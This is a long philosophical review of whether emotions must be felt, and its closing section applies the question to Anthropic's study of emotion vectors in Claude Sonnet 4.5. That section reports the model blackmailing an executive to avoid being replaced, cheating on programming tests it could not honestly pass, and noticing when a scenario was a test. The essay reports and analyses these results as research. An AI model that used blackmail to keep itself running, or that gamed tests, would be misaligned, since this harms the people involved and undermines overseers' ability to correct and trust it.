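Sizer argues that feelings cannot do much of what people expect emotions to do, such as making someone run away. A person who comes across a snake usually begins to react before she feels any fear, just as people start to pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel pain. If fear is the feeling of the body's response, as James thought, it cannot cause that response. James accepted this consequence. Sizer instead uses "emotion" for the coordinated response and treats the feeling as a later event that alerts the person to it.

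She also argues that feelings influence people only by giving them information they can use to decide what to do, while emotions and moods do more. Anxiety, for example, draws attention towards possible threats before the anxious person is conscious of them. Nobody can produce this bias by deciding to, so Sizer concludes that the feeling of anxiety cannot cause it.

In one of Sizer's examples, a friend tells you that you have been irritable all day. You angrily deny it, then think it over and agree. Sizer says you find out by remembering that you snapped at people and broke several pencils, and by noticing that you resent the remark. Searching for an irritable sensation doesn't tell you, she says, because irritability and anxiety feel much alike. If she is right, the man at the sink should consider how he has been handling the plates instead of searching himself for anger.

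Sizer's argument from timing works best for sudden reactions. Robert may feel angry about his pay all afternoon and then write a letter of complaint because of that feeling, and Sizer agrees that feelings can motivate deliberate actions like this. The argument also does little to refute Clore's view. Clore thinks a feeling is only one part of an emotion, so he can say that an earlier part, such as the appraisal, makes the person jump back from the snake.

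The argument is more of a problem for James and Whiting, who identify the emotion with its feeling. They can still accept that something unfelt starts the reaction but deny that it is fear, and Sizer acknowledges that there are two events, whichever one is called fear. She calls the unfelt response fear because it explains the behaviour. This means giving up the everyday idea that fear is a feeling, but James and Whiting have to reject the equally familiar idea that fear makes people jump back from snakes.

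## How much of the dispute is about the word

Sizer and James could agree that the sight of a snake sets off an unfelt response and then a feeling, and still disagree about which of the two is fear. If that is all they disagree about, their dispute is verbal, meaning that it exists only because they use the word "fear" differently. James gave the best-known example of a verbal dispute, which is about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, moves round too, so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind, so people who distinguish the two meanings have nothing left to argue about.

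The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. The same sentence can therefore start a verbal dispute between two people who agree about how the squirrel moved, and a factual dispute between two who disagree about whether it moved at all. Disputes can also be partly verbal. Some verbal disputes matter a great deal. The dispute over whether a method of interrogation counts as torture, for example, matters because the label affects how people regard the method.

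### Describing a frightened man without the word "fear"

To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers bans the disputed word and has the parties look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably verbal. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually find something, such as whether he stabbed the victim. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new terms, one for each definition.

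Under the ban, nobody may simply say that someone is afraid. The two terms for fear could be "functional fear" and "felt fear". Functional fear is a state that apparent danger triggers. It outlasts the danger, prepares the body, directs attention and inclines the person to get away, whether or not it feels like anything. Felt fear is the conscious experience of being afraid.

The novice parachutist who was amazed by his own calm while his knees knocked is a good test case. Suppose he had functional fear but no felt fear. The table shows what four theories imply about him.

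| | Did he have functional fear? | Did he have felt fear? | Name for his state | Was he afraid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clore | Yes | No | Unconscious affect, with some ingredients of fear | No |
| LeDoux | Yes | No | A defensive motive state | No |
| Berridge | Yes | No | An unconscious emotion | Yes |
| Prinz | Yes | No | An unfelt perception of the body that represents danger | Yes |

All four can accept this description of the man. They disagree only in the last two columns, where the banned word returns. But Clore and LeDoux agree less than their answers suggest. For Clore, fear requires an appraisal as well as a feeling, whereas LeDoux identifies it with the feeling. So they would disagree about whether the woman is angry when her electrodes give her the feeling of anger although nobody has wronged her. That disagreement is also verbal, since both would say she has the feeling and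 has made no appraisal.

The table depends on the assumption that the parachutist had functional fear and felt nothing. Without that assumption, the four could disagree about what happened to him. Clore might doubt that an unfelt state could be specific enough to count as functional fear. Berridge and Winkielman have argued from experiments only for unfelt liking and disliking, so they would need further evidence for unfelt fear. Prinz would have to show that the man's brain was registering the changes in his body.

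### Whether people had feelings they did not report

Whether the parachutist had a feeling he did not report seems to be a question of fact. The drink experiments by Winkielman and colleagues do not settle such questions, because the students may have had feelings too weak or brief to report. In larger studies, researchers could ask people how they feel several times during a reaction and look for physical signs that distinguish fear from mere alertness.

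Such studies would still rely on what people say. The Transmitter asked 13 researchers how to improve communication about emotion, and they disagree considerably about relying on reports. One writes that a person's own word is the only widely accepted criterion for whether an emotion is present. Another thinks researchers should not give priority to verbal answers, and mentions overtired toddlers who furiously deny that it is bedtime. A third suggests that infants and animals may have some access to their own experiences and may report them through behaviour.

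Banning the word "fear" also leaves the word "feel" in place, and some philosophers would want to ban that too. Chalmers thinks people can agree about everything a mouse does and still have a real disagreement about whether it is conscious, although they can state it only with words such as "conscious", "experience" and "feel". He calls this a bedrock dispute because they have no more basic terms for stating it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. On his view, there may be no further fact about whether the parachutist felt an unreported fear. Someone who agrees with Block that experience can occur without access will think there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it.

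Evidence about unreported feelings would also affect the two sides differently. If researchers found that functional fear never occurs without felt fear, Berridge and Prinz would have to give up the claim that people have fears they do not feel. But a clear case of functional fear without felt fear would not refute Clore or LeDoux, because they could describe it as they describe the parachutist.

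### Whether felt and unfelt fear are one natural kind

Philosophers call a category a natural kind when its members resemble one another for some underlying reason, so that scientists can study a few and draw conclusions about the rest. For example, chemists can test a few pieces of gold and conclude that all gold conducts electricity. If felt and unfelt cases of functional fear formed one natural kind, scientists would have a reason to give them one name, whatever people ordinarily call them.

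Majeed argues that LeDoux's findings make it doubtful that fear is a natural kind. He starts from the philosopher Paul Griffiths's 1997 argument that the category of emotion covers too many unrelated things to be a natural kind. Griffiths thought that a few basic emotions, including fear, could still be natural kinds because each involves a response that humans share with related species. He wanted scientists to group traits by common ancestry rather than common function. A bat's wing and a pigeon's wing do the same job, but they evolved separately, so discoveries about one may not hold for the other.

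Griffiths assumed that the bodily responses in fear coincide with the feeling. Majeed replies that the ordinary word "fear" covers both, but that different mechanisms produce them. What scientists learn about the responses may therefore not hold for the feeling. He concludes that the responses may be a natural kind but that we can no longer say without qualification that fear is one.

This conclusion depends on Griffiths's requirement that a shared mechanism explain why the features of a kind occur together. Scarantino, like Lemaire, thinks of a kind as a loose cluster of properties. He takes the idea from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who allows several imperfect mechanisms to explain why the properties occur together. Scarantino applies the idea only to basic fear, but defensive responses and feelings of fear might also form a cluster, since on LeDoux's own theory the responses help to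 produce the feelings.

Another, more basic problem with using LeDoux's findings to separate felt fear from unfelt fear is that everyone agrees felt fear has something unfelt fear lacks. Finding a separate mechanism for the feeling is therefore not surprising. Scarantino and Prinz care about whether the rest of the state is the same in both cases. On Scarantino's account, the same basic fear becomes conscious when the brain represents it, and on Prinz's, the same perception becomes conscious through attention.

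Researchers could test whether felt and unfelt reactions to the same kind of threat reflect one underlying state. They could compare the reactions' effects on heart rate, attention and later avoidance, and see whether a drug that weakens one also weakens the other. Similar results would suggest that the underlying state is the same. Many differences besides the feeling would be good reason to treat the reactions as two kinds.

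Even if the conscious and unconscious states that people call emotions turned out to be two different kinds, the evidence would not show which kind should keep the name. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and jewellers still call both jade.

### What a definition is for

Scarantino says he and LeDoux differ over vocabulary because they disagree about what a theory of emotion should chiefly explain. LeDoux thinks it should explain how feelings arise, while Scarantino thinks it should explain how emotions motivate behaviour. Evidence can show which definition better serves each purpose, but not which purpose matters more.

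The purpose is clearer in treatment, because many patients want to stop feeling afraid. LeDoux (2014) suggests that symptoms arising from conscious and non-conscious processes may have different risk factors and respond to different treatments. Researchers could test this in clinical trials by measuring avoidance, bodily arousal and reported fear separately, however they define "emotion".

Researchers could test which vocabulary misleads more people by describing the same experiment to several groups of scientists in different terms and asking what the experiment shows about feelings. LeDoux thinks imprecise terms can also make research harder to reproduce. A physician among the researchers who answered The Transmitter asks for standard definitions and fuller descriptions of methods. These would help regardless of which definition scientists choose.

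Surveys that describe someone with functional fear but no feeling could show what "fear" already means, or that it has no single meaning. Chalmers thinks such results are interesting in themselves and can sometimes be evidence about other things. If people value freedom, for example, learning what they mean by "freedom" helps show what they value. But once two people agree about what functional fear and felt fear each do, he would not expect much about fear to depend on which state English speakers call "fear".

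### Whether only the word is left

Whether the dispute about unconscious emotion is verbal depends on who is disagreeing. LeDoux and Scarantino come closest to a purely verbal dispute, because their accounts of the brain are so similar. Clore and Berridge agree that affect can guide behaviour without being felt. They might still disagree about whether an unfelt state can be as specific as fear or anger, but if Berridge turned out to be right about that, they would disagree only about what to call such a state.

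Goldie and Díaz disagree about whether someone who sincerely denies a feeling may have had one without noticing it. Their disagreement is factual and can be stated without the word "emotion". Prinz and Block disagree about whether people can experience something they are not attending to, which is also a factual question, or at least Block takes it to be one.

Whiting would probably object that he is describing what fear is, not recommending how to use a word. Chalmers considers a similar protest from people who agree about everything except which of two things is "really" the thing in dispute, and he finds it hard to see what they could still disagree about. Whiting can still make one substantial claim under the ban, that felt fear has no hidden parts beyond the way it feels. But someone could accept this and still believe that people often have functional fear without felt fear.

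*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. The diagnosis is easier here because Ortony says his conditions for emotion are stipulations, and LeDoux has described his later position as new mainly in its terminology. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. Goldie and Díaz would have no reason to stop, but LeDoux and Scarantino could stop arguing about whether unfelt fear is possible and argue instead about which vocabulary to adopt.

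### Choosing a definition as a substantive question

People who agree on all the facts can still have good reasons to argue about a definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that suits science. Scarantino borrows two tests from Carnap for judging an explication. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one, and it must be fruitful, meaning that scientists can make interesting generalisations about everything it covers.

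Scarantino uses these tests to defend "basic fear". Critics point out that everyday fears vary widely in their facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. He replies that this variation is not evidence against a narrower concept, just as facts about long-term memory do not refute a theory of short-term memory. His critics would need to show that basic fear is too unlike ordinary fear to be called fear, or that instances of basic fear have too little in common with each other.

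Neither side of the wider dispute has a clear advantage on similarity. A definition that requires feeling fits the most familiar cases of fear and anger, but it excludes Joan's love for her partner while she sleeps, and perhaps the anger others see in someone who sincerely denies being angry. Dropping the requirement can bring these cases in, but it also implies that a terrified person could feel nothing, which many people would find odd.

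If people can discount only the reactions they feel, such as a mood caused by the weather, a category limited to felt reactions will help psychologists predict people's judgments. A category that also includes unfelt reactions may help them predict posture, attention and heart rate. Both categories could be fruitful, in which case science needs both and the tests do not determine which should be called "emotion".

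Some philosophers use "conceptual engineering" for the wider practice of assessing and improving concepts, including for practical or moral purposes. Chalmers cites Sally Haslanger, who asks what words like "race" and "gender" should mean, given the roles they play in people's lives. He points out that the accepted meaning of an important word affects which questions people ask and which inferences they find natural. So people who agreed on all the facts about free will might still disagree about whether to keep the term, because it can support both useful moral judgments and harsh punishment.

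Some of the researchers who answered The Transmitter argue for their definitions in this practical way. One favours a broad definition of emotion because it would help scientists connect human experience with that of other species. Another wants concepts close enough to everyday psychology that scientists are still studying the same thing, but revised enough to be useful to them. These two requirements are close to Carnap's two tests. The same researcher recommends distinguishing between states, experiences and concepts of fear, as scientists have done with vision and memory.

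Other respondents doubt that "emotion" is worth defining. One says researchers usually assume that emotions form a useful scientific category and then look for its boundaries, when they may instead have to revise the category, split it or give it up. Another says the term is too broad to be of scientific value. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* similarly describes the field as a loose collection of research projects, each with its own notion of emotion. If these writers are right, probably no single condition, whether a feeling or a function, unites everything people call an emotion. Researchers could then drop the general question of whether emotions must be felt and ask which particular states can occur without feeling.

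### The exchange between Adolphs and Barrett

*What is An Emotion?* is a 2019 dialogue in which the physicist Leonard Mlodinow questions two neuroscientists, Ralph Adolphs and Lisa Feldman Barrett. He asks them about a woman who sees a threatening figure on a dark street, walks faster, and keeps up the pace for several minutes after the encounter. A fruit fly also speeds up when it meets a threat and keeps going for several minutes.

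Adolphs said that both the woman and the fly show fear, although the woman's fear involves much more information. Barrett said that neither shows fear, because observers infer it. On her theory, each brain draws on similar past events to plan the fast walking. The woman's brain can use events that resemble the present one only in meaning, such as threats she has read about, while the fly's brain probably needs a physical resemblance.

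Adolphs and Barrett agree about a good deal if we set aside the word "fear". Both accept that the woman and the fly walked faster and that the woman's state is more complex than the fly's. Barrett also accepts that an instance of an emotion is a functional state. One remaining disagreement is whether discoveries about flies will hold for people. Adolphs hopes that studying simple animals will reveal general principles, while Barrett thinks that using one name for both states creates false confidence that the discoveries will carry over. Experiments can settle whether each discovery does.

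Adolphs and Barrett also disagree about whether a state has an objective function. Adolphs compares emotions with the heart, whose function is to pump blood, and says that evolution gave a rat's fear the function of defending it from threats. Barrett replies that a lung specialist might say the heart's function is to carry oxygen to the tissues. In her view, people treat certain movements and bodily changes as emotional much as they treat pieces of paper as money. If one scientist says a motionless rat is afraid and another says it is confused and vigilant, she thinks neither can claim to be objectively right.

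Adolphs has a reasonable answer to the rat example. Scientists can find out what else affects the rat's behaviour and what it does next, and a frightened rat should differ from a confused one. Barrett can reply that each new observation also needs interpretation. But as Adolphs points out, astronomers have to interpret what they see through telescopes too, and few people conclude that stars are not objective.

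Adolphs and Barrett also use "experience" differently. Adolphs took Barrett's theory to be only about conscious feelings, and she corrected him. She uses "emotional experience" to mean being aware that one is in a particular emotional state and being able to label it, which is closer to reflective consciousness than to feeling. She thinks many animals may have pleasant or unpleasant experiences without emotional experiences in this sense. So when she says that an emotion need not include an emotional experience, she does not mean that it can be unfelt.

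### Whether the two sides can understand each other

*What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) argues that misunderstandings in emotion research go deeper than definitions. It describes two research traditions. In the "typological" tradition, a word such as "anger" names a group of very similar states that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. In the "relational" tradition, it names a varied collection of events whose nature depends partly on the situation and on a perceiver. Barrett and Theriault call these traditions incommensurable, meaning that the two sides use similar words but rely on such different assumptions that they talk past each other.

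Their main example is an analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries looked at photographs of posed faces. The participants labelled scowls as anger more often than they would have by chance. Researchers in the typological tradition can take this as evidence that people everywhere express anger by scowling. Those in the relational tradition may conclude only that people see scowls as angry under the conditions of these experiments. A respondent to The Transmitter describes the field in the same way and says that evidence cannot resolve even its most basic questions.

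If this is right, Chalmers's test will not work between the two traditions, because it requires a vocabulary that both sides understand in the same way. But the exchange between Adolphs and Barrett suggests that the two sides share enough of one. Barrett corrected his reading of her theory and cited evidence that he would have to take seriously. In one study, neurons in rats' amygdalas became more active when the rats began looking for food or gave up because of a threat. The same neurons became more active in tasks without explicit threats or rewards, and seemed to track the rats' speed. Anyone in either tradition who thinks that such neurons respond specifically to threats has to explain this result.

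The split between the traditions also does not match the dispute about feeling. As Scarantino explains, Panksepp and Ekman both believed in basic emotions. Panksepp thought the circuits behind them also produce feelings, but Ekman denied that a basic emotion has to include a feeling. In the other tradition, the psychologist James Russell thinks people construct emotions, but he allows for emotional episodes in which the person does not feel the underlying pleasant or unpleasant state, though they could. A researcher can therefore change her mind about whether emotions must be felt without leaving her tradition.

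## What each view implies for calling machine states emotions

Adolphs and Barrett agreed that a fruit fly speeds up after a threat, but only Adolphs called the fly afraid. The same kind of question now arises with large language models, which are programs trained to predict what comes next in a text and then trained further to answer people as a helpful assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions such as desperation and that change what the model does.

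### The "desperate" pattern in Claude

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. The stories could not name the emotion, so they had to convey it through details like body language, tone of voice and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that occur in neutral text, and called the result an emotion vector.

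These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because a painkiller had taken all their pain away. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active just before the model replied, although the user still expressed only relief.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity or subtracted them. In one scenario, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's activity, the figure rose to 72 per cent. When they subtracted that vector or added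 the "calm" one, it fell to zero. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test.

They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly boosted it. In one example with the vector boosted, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

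These effects are more specific than those in the drink experiments, which compared only positive and negative reactions. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so negativity alone does not explain the effect of the "desperate" vector. Adding a large amount of the "angry" vector led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, and it lost its leverage as a result.

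Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour "modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion" and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They write that these "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions", and they leave open whether an AI system could have such experiences.

Even an actor playing a desperate man would meet the researchers' definition, because he behaves like one and his understanding of desperation guides his performance, but he need not be desperate. The comparison fits because the researchers think the model learned these representations by predicting what people in texts would do, and they liken the model to an author writing a character called Claude. They still consider the representations important, since the model does its work by playing that character. Unlike an actor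 who robs a bank on stage and takes no money, the model actually produced the cheating code.

### If an emotion must be felt

Whiting holds that desperation is just a feeling, so the "desperate" vector could at most cause or accompany it. Clore and LeDoux also hold that an emotion requires a conscious feeling. On all three views, Claude can be desperate only if it consciously feels desperate. Being conscious would not be enough, since a conscious system might have other experiences but no emotions.

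Clore's theory nevertheless suits computers in one respect, since he, Ortony and Collins intended their account in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* as a basis for computer models of emotion. They hold that people use their goals to judge events, their standards to judge actions and their tastes to judge objects. A program might make such appraisals too. But the book describes fear as a negative feeling about the prospect of an undesirable event, so a program that only made the appraisal would not be afraid. Clore accepts that affect can guide behaviour without being felt, so he could still call the program's state unconscious affect if something in the program really evaluated things as good or bad.

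Ortony and colleagues also distinguish an emotion from its schema, the organised knowledge of its typical causes and effects that a word such as "grief" brings to mind. They suspect that psychologists have sometimes learned about schemas when they thought they were learning about emotions. The emotion vectors may likewise represent schemas rather than emotions, because they come from stories about fictional characters. Their effect on behaviour does not rule this out, because an active concept can change behaviour without an emotion, as the hidden guilt words may have done.

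A review of LeDoux's 2023 book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, quotes him as saying that people can feel aroused without emotion words but need the word "fear" to feel fear. The reviewer infers that infants and animals cannot feel fear. Claude, by contrast, has the word and a detailed concept of fear but no known feeling of arousal to apply them to.

LeDoux and Brown also held that to feel fear, a person must represent herself as the one in danger. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion representations used only for Claude. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The model represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other party's, but this does not distinguish Claude from other speakers. The researchers could not rule out that their methods had missed a representation specific to Claude.

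In May 2026 LeDoux and three colleagues published an article on the science of consciousness. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the article takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. They argue that many common experiments, such as those that hide a picture behind a mask, reduce the brain's general processing of the picture as well as the experience of seeing it. A supposed marker of consciousness may therefore only reflect information processing, which AI systems also do. They recommend studying conditions such as blindsight, which affect experience more than processing.

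Some of LeDoux's other remarks emphasise biology. In a passage he gave to Horgan, he calls every aspect of a human being, including consciousness, biological "deep down". In The Creative Process' *Exploring Consciousness, AI & Creativity with JOSEPH LEDOUX*, he traces consciousness to "four billion years of biological accidents". These remarks concern how consciousness arose in living things and do not imply that a machine could never have it.

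Verbal reports are little help in deciding whether a machine's states are emotions. Berridge describes LeDoux as treating them as the "gold standard" of evidence for emotion. Animals and infants can't meet that standard, and a language model can meet it too easily because it has learned from text in which people describe their feelings. When a user praised Claude lavishly, the version without the later assistant training replied that it was flattered, while the finished version replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The later training changed the model's report, but this is not evidence that it also changed a feeling.

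### If function is enough

Adolphs accepts the possibility of machine emotions most directly. Adolphs and Andler write that they "certainly believe" robots could have emotions in principle. They think the same emotion could occur in very different hardware if the pattern of causes and effects were the same. They would look mainly to evolution to learn what an animal's emotion is for, and to engineering for a robot's. In a later essay, Adolphs suggests that the alien scientists in his thought experiment could be AIs with no conscious experience. None of this implies that any existing machine has emotions.

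Claude's "desperate" state has several of the features on Adolphs and Andler's list. Emotion vectors can become more active as a situation becomes more serious. The main dimension on which they differ has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The "desperate" vector responds to failed tests, a shrinking allowance of text and threats of restriction, and it can promote blackmail or cheating.

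Persistence is less clear. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a detector to find lasting emotions in characters who hid them or talked about something else. It worked on dialogues like those it was trained on but gave messy results on ordinary text. They suggest the model may retrieve an emotion from earlier text when needed instead of keeping a pattern continuously active. Adolphs could accept this as persistence, since he identifies emotions by what they do and not by how a system produces them.

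Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, agree that Claude could have emotions without feeling them, but think there isn't enough evidence that it does. They argue that human emotions reorganise how people process information. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats. Claude's computation has the same structure at each step, whichever emotion vector is active, and they see no evidence of a lasting change in how it weighs information.

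Goldenberg and Gross also object that the same human emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity, whereas Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion. This objection is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary. A machine also need not produce an emotion the way a brain does, as they accept when they attribute collective fear to groups of people.

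Their point about reorganisation is stronger, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not test for it directly. When they suppressed the "calm" vector, the model's written reasoning became agitated, and it interrupted itself and jumped between ideas before cheating. The change could be in how the model worked on the problem or only in how it wrote about it. Researchers could test whether the "desperate" vector makes a model overlook information unrelated to the threat, as fear does in people.

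Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, also finds no evidence yet that the vectors coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, but concludes that language models have a "limited but genuine" form of functional emotional organisation. Zare agrees with Goldenberg and Gross about much of the evidence, so they may disagree mainly about how much of an emotion's usual role a state must play to count as a functional emotion.

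Adolphs and Andler also hold that a state's function depends on its history. The "desperate" representation probably first developed because it helped the model predict what desperate people would do. If that is still its function, it serves to model desperation, much as a weather model serves to predict storms. Later training may have given it a new function, guiding Claude's own responses. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this possibility but found that the vectors' activity was largely similar before and after that training. On this view, people could all agree that Claude felt nothing and still be unsure whether it had an emotion.

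### If an emotion needs motivation, a body or a liking reaction

On Díaz's view, Claude can have emotions only if it has desires or other motivations. Claude does have fairly orderly preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

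These choices do not show that Claude wants anything in Díaz's sense. A programming task offers better evidence. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model repeatedly failed the tests and less active once its cheat worked, which looks like a reaction to a blocked goal. But as with the thermostat, Díaz would need a theory of desire to say whether the model wants anything, and he would need to decide whether any desire belongs to the model or only to the character it is playing.

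Prinz allows unfelt emotions, but his theory still excludes Claude, because it defines an emotion as a perception of changes in one's own body and Claude has no body to perceive. The emotion vectors may partly represent racing hearts and clenched fists, since the stories described them, but the hearts and fists belonged to the characters. Prinz also allows the brain state involved in an emotion to occur without a bodily change, but that state is still part of a system for perceiving the body, which Claude lacks. A robot that monitored its own temperature, power and movement would be a better candidate. If those changed in a distinctive pattern when it met danger, and its perception of the pattern had the function of detecting danger, Prinz could call the perception fear even if the robot felt nothing.

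Berridge's view requires something like the core "liking" that normally underlies pleasure. Claude's choices are poor evidence of "liking", because choosing an activity seems closer to what he calls "wanting". Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "happy" vector became more active when the model could easily answer a question about running, which is a little closer to a rat licking its lips at sugar. But the model was also writing phrases such as "Great question!", so the vector may have reflected only the cheerful tone of the reply. Better evidence would be a reaction to getting something, distinct from choosing it, that grew stronger when the system needed that thing more.

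The verdicts below follow from the theories and are not the theorists' own statements about Claude.

| View | What the "desperate" state would need in order to be an emotion | Verdict on the present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whiting | To be a conscious feeling | Unknown, because nobody knows whether Claude feels anything |
| Clore | An appraisal and a conscious feeling | Unknown; without the feeling it could at most be unconscious affect |
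| LeDoux | A conscious experience of being desperate | Unknown; without the experience it is only a state that controls behaviour |
| Adolphs | Most of the functional features of an emotion, and a suitable history | Possible, but persistence, coordination and function are in doubt |
| Díaz | To treat something as relevant to the system's motivations | Depends on whether Claude has desires of its own |
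| Prinz | To be a perception of the system's own body | No, whether or not Claude is conscious |
| Berridge | A core reaction such as "liking" or its negative counterpart | Not established |

### Two mistaken inferences

A machine does not necessarily have feelings just because researchers describe it as having emotions. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (2026), compares this use of "emotion" with talk of a laptop's memory. People know that a laptop stores and retrieves a photograph without experiencing a recollection. Rust thinks a different word would probably prevent confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find. Adding "functional" to "emotion" may not be enough to prevent it, as LeDoux found with adding "implicit" to "fear".

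Rust then suggests that something like emotion can exist without feeling, because there is no evidence that Claude has feelings. This does not follow, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not test for feelings, and a lack of evidence for them does not show that they are absent. If Claude did feel desperate, its state would not be an example of emotion without feeling. The study therefore cannot refute the view that emotions must be felt, even if the "desperate" state turns out to have every functional feature of an emotion.

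Even if a machine feels nothing, a state in it can still control its behaviour as an emotion would. LeDoux's account of freezing in rats gives good reason to think so, because it does not rely on a feeling. Anthropic likewise describes functional emotions as important whether or not they correspond to feelings. In the programming tasks, the "desperate" vector greatly increased cheating, at least once without any visible sign of desperation in the text. Someone who accepts LeDoux's vocabulary can refuse to call this state an emotion, but would still need to know about it to predict when the model will cheat.
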